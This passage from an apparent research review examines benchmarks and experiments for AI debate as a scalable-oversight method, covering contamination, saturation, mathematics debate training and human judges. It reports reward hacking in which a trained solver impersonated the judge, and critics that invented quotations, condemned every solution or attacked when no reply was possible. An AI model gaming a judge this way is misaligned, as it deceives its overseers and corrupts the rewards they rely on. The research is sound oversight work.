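The weakness of this plan is that the model is small. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 7B, which is a similar size, did no better with a debate about a hidden article than with no help. A judge that cannot follow the debate might show a large effect of memory because it has nothing else to go on. Training a stronger open model on the stories would avoid this but cost much more. Even then, the untouched copy might have seen the stories in its original training, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

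## Do longer, newer or rewritten texts make the test hard again?

Researchers could replace QuALITY's stories instead of checking whether a judge remembers them. Book-length texts mainly address saturation, because they give models more to read and connect, while recent, private or rewritten texts mainly address contamination.

Harder questions matter most for sandwiching and open debates, because both depend on the model making mistakes. A debate that hides the text from the judge mostly needs an unfamiliar text, and would work less well if the debaters misread it.

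### Book-length tests

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,305 questions on 89 English novels. The novels average more than 200,000 tokens, about 40 times the length of a QuALITY passage. Most of the question writers were students of English literature, and they chose novels they already knew. They wrote half of the questions from templates that targeted weaknesses the researchers had found in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and the other half freely. Each question has a free-form and a four-option multiple-choice version. On a sample of 100 questions, people who knew the novels scored 90% on the free-form versions and 97% on the multiple-choice versions.

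In 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet had the best free-form score, 53.7%, and GPT-4 had the best multiple-choice score, 71.8%. Part of GPT-4's difficulty was its 128,000-token window, which forced the team to cut off the ends of longer novels.

The newest scores are much higher. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave the whole of each novel to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with a million-token context window, which answered 71.9% of the free-form questions correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 67.0% on a sample of at most 100 questions. Models have closed about half of the gap between the best score of 2024 and the human score. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different models to grade the answers. Models stronger than GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 also now exist.

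Free-form scores also make the questions look harder than they would be in a debate, where the judge chooses between given answers. GPT-4 scored 46.9% free-form, and giving it answer options let it get nearly half of the remaining questions right. If the options helped GLM-5.3 at the same rate, it would score about 85%.

*LongBench v2* (2024) has 503 four-option questions about books and other material. Its six groups include questions about single documents, sets of documents, long dialogues and code repositories. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) gives the texts' length as 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts scored 53.7% within 15 minutes, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%. The expert score is a poor estimate of the maximum achievable score, since nobody can read a long book in 15 minutes. Developers still report results on this benchmark,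 but they can score and filter the questions themselves, as the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) does with a reduced set of 416, so the answers are available to anyone who trains a model.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write questions from 103 English and Chinese novels and encyclopedia articles about them. The tested models do not see the articles. The team then asked four leading models every question without the book and dropped any question that at least one of them answered correctly. Checks on correctness and popularity also removed questions, but the closed-book test accounted for most of the drop from 11,584 questions to 1,124. On the remaining questions, the best closed-book score was 11.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score with the book, 79.6%.

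This closed-book filter works better than it would on two-option questions, because a model rarely guesses a free-form answer correctly. But its protection is unlikely to last. Du and colleagues kept a question only if a model with web search could confirm the answer, so evidence for every answer was already online, where later models could learn it.

### Why combining facts is harder than finding one

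In early tests of long context windows, models had to find a "needle in a haystack", an unrelated sentence inserted into a long text. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) compared this with a more natural task in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. Their benchmark, NoCha, contains 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about 67 books that average 127,000 tokens. A model receives the book and one claim at a time, and scores only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing gives 25%. GPT-4-Turbo had found every needle in texts of similar length, but it got only 40.2% of these pairs right.

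A needle stands out from the surrounding text, and finding it answers the question. A claim about how a character changes may depend on ten scenes, none of which contains the answer. If a model finds and understands each scene with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* scenes right with probability pᵏ. When *p* is 95%, that is 95% for one scene but only 60% for ten. Real errors are not independent, and a reader can sometimes infer a missing piece, but small errors still add up. A claim that something never happens is even harder to check, because the evidence is the whole book.

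Karpinska and colleagues asked readers how much of the book they needed in order to check the claims in 121 of the pairs. Almost half of these pairs required reasoning over the whole book. The table shows how often the commercial models got each kind of pair right, and how GPT-4o did when it was given only the 50 excerpts that a keyword search ranked highest.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
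|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

GPT-4o did best overall, getting 55.8% of pairs right when it had the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues report a human score of 97.4%, but that is the share of single claims labelled correctly (148 of 152), not pairs. GPT-4o labelled about 77% of single claims correctly, so on the same measure it trailed humans by about 21 points, half the gap between the reported scores.

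Making a text longer is a less reliable way to make the test hard than it used to be. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on claims about a short story fell by as much as 44.5 points when the model had to read the whole collection containing the story. In the later *SagaScale* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about equally well on novels of every length up to a million tokens, although other models still did worse on longer novels.

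Questions that combine evidence have stayed hard for longer, but models can now answer most of them. Zhang and colleagues also had GLM-5.3 search the novels through a small window instead of reading them whole. This made almost no difference on *NovelQA* (72.1% against 71.9%). On NovelHopQA, a benchmark whose questions link several facts, its score fell from 75.8% to 43.4%. But a model about a hundredth of its size, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to keep notes, scored 72.8% there by searching. Much of GLM-5.3's difficulty evidently came from losing track of what it had found.

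Other kinds of text can be as demanding as books. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 66.7% across six abilities on *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of online discussion threads.

### Recent and private texts

Of the 67 books in NoCha, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics that serve as a public sample. The team recruited people who had already read recent novels and paid them to write a true claim, a false claim about the same event or character, and an explanation. In one example on the NoCha website, a character called Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The explanation is that the "key" is really a cure for poisoning, which a reader learns elsewhere in the book.

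Scoring claims in pairs guards against a model that tends to call everything true or everything false. In a debate, though, the judge would see both claims and know that exactly one is true. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that, on a set of paired claims about scientific papers, this knowledge raised the share of pairs a system got right from about 73% to 93.5%. A NoCha pair might therefore be much easier as a debate question than its published scores imply.

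A novel published in 2024 was not in the training data of models from early 2024, but the training data of a 2026 model may include the book, its reviews and its plot summaries. Karpinska and colleagues promised to keep adding books, and Genie Lamp's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, a copy of the project's website, records 164 more pairs from 13 books in November 2024. Even so, researchers who repeat an old experiment with a new judge cannot assume that the books were absent from its training data. To compare the old and new judges fairly, they need books published after both models finished training.

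*CLIPPER* (2025) builds true and false claims about 479 Project Gutenberg books and reports that possible earlier exposure to the books did not affect the performance of the untrained baseline models. But those models were given the book's text, unlike the judge in a debate.

Keeping the books and claims private slows contamination but makes results harder to reproduce. Karpinska and colleagues withhold most of NoCha because the novels are under copyright and because developers might train on the claims, so other researchers cannot check the labels or rerun the test independently. In the original experiment, two Gemini models refused to answer in about 48% of cases, probably because of copyright, so their scores cover fewer books. Publishing the transcripts of a debate study would expose part of the private dataset, but withholding them would prevent readers from judging the debates.

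*LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) automates test-writing so that ageing tests can be replaced. Its program collects new research papers, BBC articles and software manuals, extracts important information and has GPT-4 write most of the questions. It made 6,899 questions from documents posted in one week of July 2023. Li and colleagues used perplexity to check for memorisation and found it negligible. A laboratory could in principle run the program again whenever a new model appears.

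*LatestEval* does little about saturation, because its texts are at most 1,800 words long and many of its questions ask for a definition, a purpose or a summary. It also suits debate poorly, because it removes the sentence an honest debater would want to quote. The program replaces the sentence that contains the answer with a placeholder, so models must infer the answer from the rest of the text.

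Fresh questions can also be easy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on new questions about the news for 14 days. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. A judge with web access could similarly look up a recent article that the experimenters meant to hide.

### Rewritten and invented stories

Rewriting an old text takes less work than finding a new one. For *XL²Bench*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024) altered novels by translating them between Chinese and English, replacing details such as names, places and times, or inserting an unrelated short story as an extra chapter. They then compared the scores of one model, InternLM2-Chat-20B, on the original and altered versions. The table shows some of the results. They scored the first two tasks by accuracy and the others by how much the model's wording overlapped with a reference answer.

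| Task | Original | Translated | Details replaced | Story inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating content in the book | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Counting chapters | 53.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Answering questions | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Summarising a chapter | 17.2 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Analysing relationships | 28.9 | 13.9 | 17.7 | 15.6 |
| Role-playing a character | 11.7 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

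Ni and colleagues conclude that the alterations reduce the effect of contamination, but the result for the inserted story gives a reason to doubt this. Inserting a story leaves the rest of the novel unchanged, so a model that remembered the novel could still use that memory. Yet the chapter-summary score fell as far as it did when the team replaced the details, so something other than lost memory must explain much of that fall. Altered texts may be harder to follow, or the new reference answers may use words that the model is less likely to choose. The two accuracy scores hardly moved, but they are weak evidence about memory because remembering a plot doesn't help much with counting chapters.

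A footnote by Karpinska and colleagues is stronger evidence that simply replacing names is not enough. They gave GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from novels in which another benchmark had changed the main names, and the model recognised the original novels and identified the changes. Those novels were publicly available and probably much better known than QuALITY's magazine stories, so new names might work better for the stories. But because renaming failed against a 2024 model, it is a weak defence against later ones.

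Changing the plot, which the previous section described as a check on the judge, is a stronger defence. But building a whole dataset this way takes a lot of work, because longer texts need more editing. An editor who changes the murderer in a detective novel may have to rewrite most of its clues.

A newly generated story needs no such editing. No existing model can have trained on it, and a researcher can specify a hidden fact, a misleading clue and the point where each appears. This addresses contamination until someone publishes the stories, but it may not address saturation, because a model tends to write plots that are typical of its training data, and another model may find them easy to predict. A judge from the same family as the model that wrote the story might guess the ending without any debate. NoCha indirectly supports this worry. Commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for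 historical novels but 38.8% for speculative fiction, perhaps because knowledge of the real world helped them with the historical novels.

Generated stories can also contradict themselves, and longer ones are more likely to. If a character's brother dies in one chapter and is alive in a later one, both debaters can quote the text accurately, and a question about whether he died has no right answer. People would have to check every story for such mistakes, which would remove much of the saving from generating stories. There seem to be no published debate experiments on generated stories to show how serious these problems are.

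### What a debate question needs besides difficulty

Besides the question and correct answer that any reading test needs, a debate needs a wrong answer that someone can defend. Even QuALITY's best distractors are an uncertain guide to which wrong answers are defensible, because Pang and colleagues found that readers often disagreed about which wrong option was most tempting. Their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

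| Dataset | Addresses saturation | Addresses contamination | Wrong answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelQA | Partly | Little, since 65 of its 89 novels are in the public domain | Three options written by GPT-4 |
| NoCha | Partly | Until models train on the books | One false claim |
| *LongBench v2* | Partly | Little, since developers have the answers | Three options |
| SagaScale | Partly | Until models learn the answers | None |
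| LatestEval | Little | Yes, while the texts are new | None |
| XL²Bench, altered novels | Partly | Uncertain | None for most tasks |

A wrong answer also needs support in the text. NovelQA and LongBench v2 come with evidence for each correct answer, but their builders had no reason to collect evidence for the wrong ones. NoCha's false claims are plausible because they closely resemble the true ones, but the book may contain no passage that seems to support them. Without such a passage, the dishonest debater may have to invent evidence or concede.

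Long books make quotation harder for the honest debater too. Even if it contained only quotations, a 900-word transcript, the longest in Khan and colleagues' experiment, could hold about a fifth of an average QuALITY story but less than 1% of an average NoCha novel. Being able to quote so little is closer to a real debate over a large body of evidence. But the questions that have stayed hard for models depend on the whole book, and no short quotation settles them. A debater could only summarise the plot, and a judge who trusts only verified quotations would have to discount the summary. If debate did badly on such questions, researchers would not know whether a dishonest argument had misled the judges or the format had prevented debaters from presenting the evidence.

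The labels must also be reliable. Du and colleagues checked 100 SagaScale questions by hand and found 95 fully correct. An error rate of 5% is tolerable for a reading test, but in a debate, a wrong label rewards the judge for believing the dishonest side.

Finally, the judge must not have read the text. The cheapest way to write questions about novels is to hire people who have already read them. This works best for popular novels, which potential human judges may also have read. SagaScale makes the problem worse by including only novels with informative encyclopedia articles, because a model used as judge has probably seen those articles.

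No published debate study seems to have used any of the six datasets in the table. Their creators present them as reading tests, and debate experiments on long passages still rely on QuALITY.

### The price of 1,000 new questions

Writing 1,000 new questions would cost $9,100 at Pang and colleagues' rate of $9.10 per question, which includes the cost of discarded questions. It would also require about 57 new stories, since QuALITY kept roughly 18 questions per text. Only about half of the questions would count as HARD, so 1,000 HARD questions would cost about $18,200, and Khan and colleagues' stricter filter would raise the cost further. These figures use 2021 pay rates and exclude any fees for story rights.

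Book-length texts would cost more because several people have to read each one. For every QuALITY passage, Pang and colleagues paid two writers and three to five untimed readers. An average NoCha novel, at about 98,600 words, takes 6.6 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At the $16 an hour that QuALITY's readers earned, one reading costs about $105, so five to seven readings cost $525 to $735 per book. With 18 questions per book, reading alone would cost between $30,000 and $42,000 for 1,000 questions. Writing 100 questions per book would cut the number of books to ten. That might suit language-model judges, which keep no memory of the book between questions, but not human judges, who would remember it.

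Existing book-length tests were far cheaper. NovelQA cost about $3,500, or $1.52 per question, and NoCha cost $3,330, or $3.33 per pair. Both teams saved money by hiring people who already knew the books and checked the results less thoroughly than Pang and colleagues did. In NoCha, a second reader checked only 152 of the 2,002 claims, at an average of $1.88 each. Having three extra readers check every claim would raise the cost of 1,000 pairs to about $14,000, if the researchers could find four people who had read each recent novel.

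Model-written questions would be cheaper still, but people would have to check them and write the incorrect answer options. Benchmarks curated by experts may also stay useful for longer, which is another reason to pay for human work.

Running the debates adds to the cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that asking GPT-5.5 all 4,708 of their test questions, with the book in its context window each time, would cost $2,577, or about 55 cents per question. A three-round debate needs six arguments, and a debater has to process the book for each one. At the same rate, 1,000 debates would cost about $3,300, unless the provider charges less for repeated text. Having the model write sixteen versions of each argument, as Khan and colleagues did, would cost more.

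## Can mathematics and other reasoning tasks supply a real gap between debater and judge?

If researchers used any of the replacement texts from the previous section, they would still have to hide it from the judge. They don't have to hide a mathematics problem, because a weaker judge can see the whole problem and still be worse than the debaters at solving it. The gap between debater and judge is then in capability instead of information. The problems also have known answers, which researchers can reserve for scoring the results.

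In the 2024 nine-task comparison, debate helped little or not at all on reasoning tasks, but the models had not been trained to debate. In newer experiments, the debater proposes its own solution, and some experiments also train it on the judge's verdicts.

### Training a solver on a weaker judge's verdicts

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles. As the solver, it writes a solution to a competition-style problem, ending in a final answer. As the critic, it reads a solution and argues that the answer is wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. Training makes outputs that earned a high reward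 more likely, while the judge stays unchanged.

They compared debate as a source of reward with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which used the same judge without a critic, and with a check against the true answers. The check serves only as an upper reference, because nobody has true answers for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

The danger in training on a judge's opinion is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. Suppose that 70 of every 100 solutions are right throughout training. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Later, the solver has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 and 24. The reward has risen from 72% to 92%, although the solver is no better at mathematics. The judge's accuracy has fallen only from 84% to 74%, partly because most solutions are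 right and a judge who accepts nearly everything still does fairly well. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of about 0. In the invented example, the MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.29.

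Without a critic, the real solver hacked the judge. It began inserting remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its MCC fell steadily as the reward rose. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation did not appear, though the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

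| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the difference between the judge alone and the true answers. This figure is based on how well the solver performs after training, while the gap recovered on QuALITY is based on how often the judge picks the right side.

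The 45% is also imprecise. The published margins of error allow anything from roughly 15% to 75%, and Kenton and colleagues note that those margins are too narrow because they counted repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The figure for true answers comes from a single training run.

However, peak accuracy probably understates the practical benefit of debate. The solver trained without a critic got worse after its peak, and a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

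The capability gap in this experiment is real but narrow. Flash Lite could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that score and ended eight points above it. By comparison, hiding the story from the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment on QuALITY created a gap of 44.5 points.

### The limits on the critic

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. In a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team solved this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will probably produce a hacked judge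 unless researchers restrict the players in some such way.

A 150-word limit may be enough to point out an arithmetic slip, but it could easily be too short to explain a subtle error in a long proof. The limit may therefore do the most harm on the problems where oversight matters most.

Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. Its standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended only on the solver losing. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, when it either pointed out steps the solver had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is acceptable in principle because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. The critic can therefore behave like a zealous lawyer, and even lie, as long as the solver improves. They acknowledge that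 the critic's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws looked more like judge hacking than good advocacy.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. But a solver trained under this weak judge and allowed to write a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without a rebuttal. Rebuttals had not helped with the normal judge. This is some of the better evidence that answering an opponent can matter, which experiments on QuALITY had not clearly shown.

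### A similar experiment on a nearly saturated dataset

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar design and saw judge exploitation get worse. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which could already solve most of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it a worse solver and left room for improvement.

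The solver's accuracy rose in every run. When the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, debate ranked between consultancy and training on the true answers, as the researchers had hoped. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, the methods no longer differed clearly, because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training began. A dataset can therefore be saturated for the judge as well as for the solver, in which case it cannot be used to test whether debate helps the judge.

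Both judges meanwhile rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with a solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

Saturation explains why the methods were hard to separate under the stronger judge, but it explains the exploitation less well. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic also overwhelmed the judge on problems that were not saturated, until they imposed a 150-word limit. Wells and colleagues let each turn run to 768 tokens, several times that length. In both experiments, the critic gained from attacking every solution, right or wrong. The word limit therefore probably did more than the harder problems to keep the judge stable. Running the same debate on an easy and a hard dataset would settle the matter,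 but neither team did this. The main results of Wells and colleagues also come from a single random seed.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Training is expensive, so other researchers have tested debate on existing models without further training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses 976 programming-contest problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model answers, and a second copy of it, the critic, decides whether it agrees. A weaker model from the same family then judges the answer. In the paper's version of consultancy, the consultant defends an answer it chose itself. A later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds three sets of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

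They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. Each is calculated as follows:

F1 = 2 × correct labels of this kind / (labels given of this kind + actual cases of this kind)

If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never rejects a wrong answer. The table gives the results for all eight combinations of task and models. In the "solution alone" column, the judge saw the proposed answer but no arguments about it.

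| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
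| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On code and grid puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers. In the other two, the critic had no useful advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases after consultancy, but in 16% to 31% with a critic present. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation of these differences as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs.

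The mathematics results are weaker than the comparison with consultancy suggests. All three judges did worse after hearing a consultant than after seeing the solution alone, so debate looked good partly because consultancy did harm. Compared with seeing the solution alone, debate raised scores by five points for the larger Qwen pair, made no difference for gpt-oss, and lowered them by five points for the smaller Qwen pair. In plain accuracy, debate beat consultancy by between 1.5 and 5.0 points.

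These gains also depend on keeping the judge weak. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge of the same programming debates with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written them. The score with debate hardly changed (0.833 to 0.837), but the score with consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With a simpler judging prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The capability gap closes as judges improve, unless critics improve as quickly.

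There is also some doubt about whether this is debate. The critic may agree with the solver, and a commenter on the post called the arrangement "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accept that their protocol is not adversarial. They also found that rebuttals added nothing and that judges often followed critics who were wrong, so the method may work mainly by passing on a stronger model's opinion. That can be useful if the critic is honest, but debate is supposed to protect the judge when the stronger model is dishonest.

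Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came closer to testing the adversarial part. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, then gave more weight to the solutions and critiques that did best with a weak judge. This best-of-N selection is a rough substitute for training. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered their accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference. The main experiment had only 28 questions across three kinds of task, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

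### Contamination in public mathematics problems

MATH has been public for years, so models have had many chances to train on it. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for problems from MATH-500, a commonly used subset. For 53% of the problems long enough to test, a 15-word run from the middle of the problem appeared in the data.

Exposure has a different effect here than on QuALITY because the judge is allowed to see everything. A judge that has memorized a final answer can compare it with the solver's and ignore the debate, which closes the capability gap. A solver that has memorized the answers starts training close to the maximum score.

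Memorized answers may also make a bad reward look good. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had improved on MATH-500 even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. According to Anand, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, but almost none of the problems that were newer than the model. It also answered 20% of MATH-500 correctly from the first 60% of each question. If training of any kind can bring out memorized answers, a rise in accuracy during debate training is not enough to show that debate supplied a useful reward. A control run with random rewards would show how much accuracy rises without one.

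Anand's study also shows that predictable wording can produce false signs of memorisation in a completion test. When shown the first 80% of recent competition problems, many of which end in a predictable request such as "Find m+n", models completed 8.6% of them exactly. When shown 60%, they completed none exactly. After comparing each model with models from other families, Anand still found signs of memorisation specific to Qwen2.5, but very little in the small Qwen3 models. This is slight evidence that memorisation does not explain the high starting scores of Wells and colleagues' larger Qwen3 model. It is slight because models derived from Qwen2.5-Math also passed the test, although Qwen2.5-Math itself had failed it.

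In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination directly by training small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to about ten copies made little difference to accuracy, while about a hundred raised it to its maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero. The models had at most 344 million parameters and could not solve MATH problems they had not seen, so the experiment cannot show how a capable model would combine memory with reasoning.

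Long solutions were harder to recall, and adding randomness to the model's output cut the most contaminated models' accuracy by a factor of up to 40, because a model reciting a solution has to get hundreds of words right in a row. Neither effect offers much protection against contamination in a judge, which needs to recall only a final answer.

Changing the numbers in a problem is a much easier check than changing the facts in a story. Someone has to recalculate the answer and confirm that the problem is still about as hard, but they don't have to rewrite other scenes to match.

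New contests offer another defence. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which Kenton and colleagues' problems resemble, has 30 new problems a year. According to *USA* (2026), every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. But 30 problems a year are far too few for comparing similar methods. An experiment would need about 6,900 independent answers per method, or 230 years of AIME problems, to reliably detect the difference between accuracies of 72.6% and 74.7%, by the formula given earlier.

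Kenton and colleagues used a private dataset instead, so outsiders cannot check whether the Gemini models had already seen similar problems.

### How quickly reasoning tasks saturate

Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they considered were saturated or poorly labelled. Their models already scored as high as the quality of the labels allowed on two sets of logic puzzles, an earlier version of ARC-AGI and the programming test HumanEval+. Arcadia Alignment chose its main questions from those that its debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly less than 60% of the time, because easier ones left too little room for improvement. Expert science questions such as GPQA do not avoid this problem, since Elasky and colleagues list graduate-level science among the areas where leading models already succeed.

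As models improve, faulty labels make up a growing share of their apparent errors, as on QuALITY. Elasky and colleagues examined BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and flagged problems in 57% of them, such as ambiguous instructions or tests that reject valid programs. They argue that such faults harm debate more than consultancy, because a critic can win by truthfully pointing out that a valid program will fail a broken test.

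One advantage of mathematics over reading comprehension is that harder problems are always available. A mathematics problem can be extremely hard and still have a single answer, whereas the answer to a question about a short story becomes a matter of opinion if the question is made too difficult. Researchers can also leave room for improvement by choosing a smaller solver, as Kenton and colleagues did when they trained a Flash-class model. The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably find AIME-style problems easy. The capability gap therefore depends on both models and the set of problems, and researchers have to measure it again whenever any of the three changes.

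### Questions without checkable answers

A correct final answer can conceal bad reasoning. In one of Elasky and colleagues' trial debates about mathematics, a critic approved a solution with the right answer even though nobody had justified its central step. In another, the critic endorsed a tidy argument for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a flaw in a solution still has to decide whether the final answer is right, and may have to solve the problem from scratch to do so. The theory of debate assumes that finding a flaw is much easier than solving the problem, so scoring only the final answer may understate what debate can do.

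It is unclear whether success in mathematics carries over to judgements about research plans, policy or the quality of writing. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that work on scalable oversight generally assumes that the right answer can be certified. Formally, this means that the question lies in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that begins with P and NP and lies within PSPACE. Competition problems fit this assumption well, because a judge can in principle check each step of a solution. Many questions about whether a research plan is promising do not break down into steps that a judge can check.

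Kenton and colleagues call transfer to such questions the most critical open problem. They expect a judge to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when no exact answer constrains either side. In a side experiment, they cut the training data to a fifth. A solver trained on true answers then did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while a solver trained on the judge's verdicts showed a smaller difference in reward. They suggest that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A solver could therefore learn tricks on a few poorly judged questions and use them on many others.

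The mathematics experiments are still a useful minimum test. A protocol that cannot keep a judge reliable when every step can be checked is unlikely to do so when the steps are vague. For less exact tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a stronger model in place of the answer key. That would work only to the extent that the stronger model does not share the weaker judge's blind spots, and researchers would have trouble checking this without true answers.

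## Can disputed claims and solutions with known errors serve instead?

In both reading tests and competition mathematics, the judge decides whether an answer is right. Some researchers have changed that task. In one group of experiments, people judge whether a disputed factual claim is true, so they start with beliefs of their own. Other researchers use datasets of worked solutions, each with a known mistake, and record whether anyone finds it. One proposal instead keeps the questions and changes the score so that debate can be compared with other oversight methods.

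### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." They took 121 claims from CheckCOVID, a public dataset whose labels are based on scientific articles. To find judges with firm opinions, they surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

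Each judge first said whether the claim was true and how confident they were. They then read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, could ask questions in each round, and answered again. The debaters could cite web sources that the judge could not see, so the design still has an information gap. The team deliberately included misinformation sites among the sources, which gave the debater on the wrong side something to cite. But GPT-4o had expanded short search snippets into longer texts, so a model had written some of the evidence.

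| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Consultancy did badly because judges tended to believe the consultant. They gave the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended it, and in 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one.

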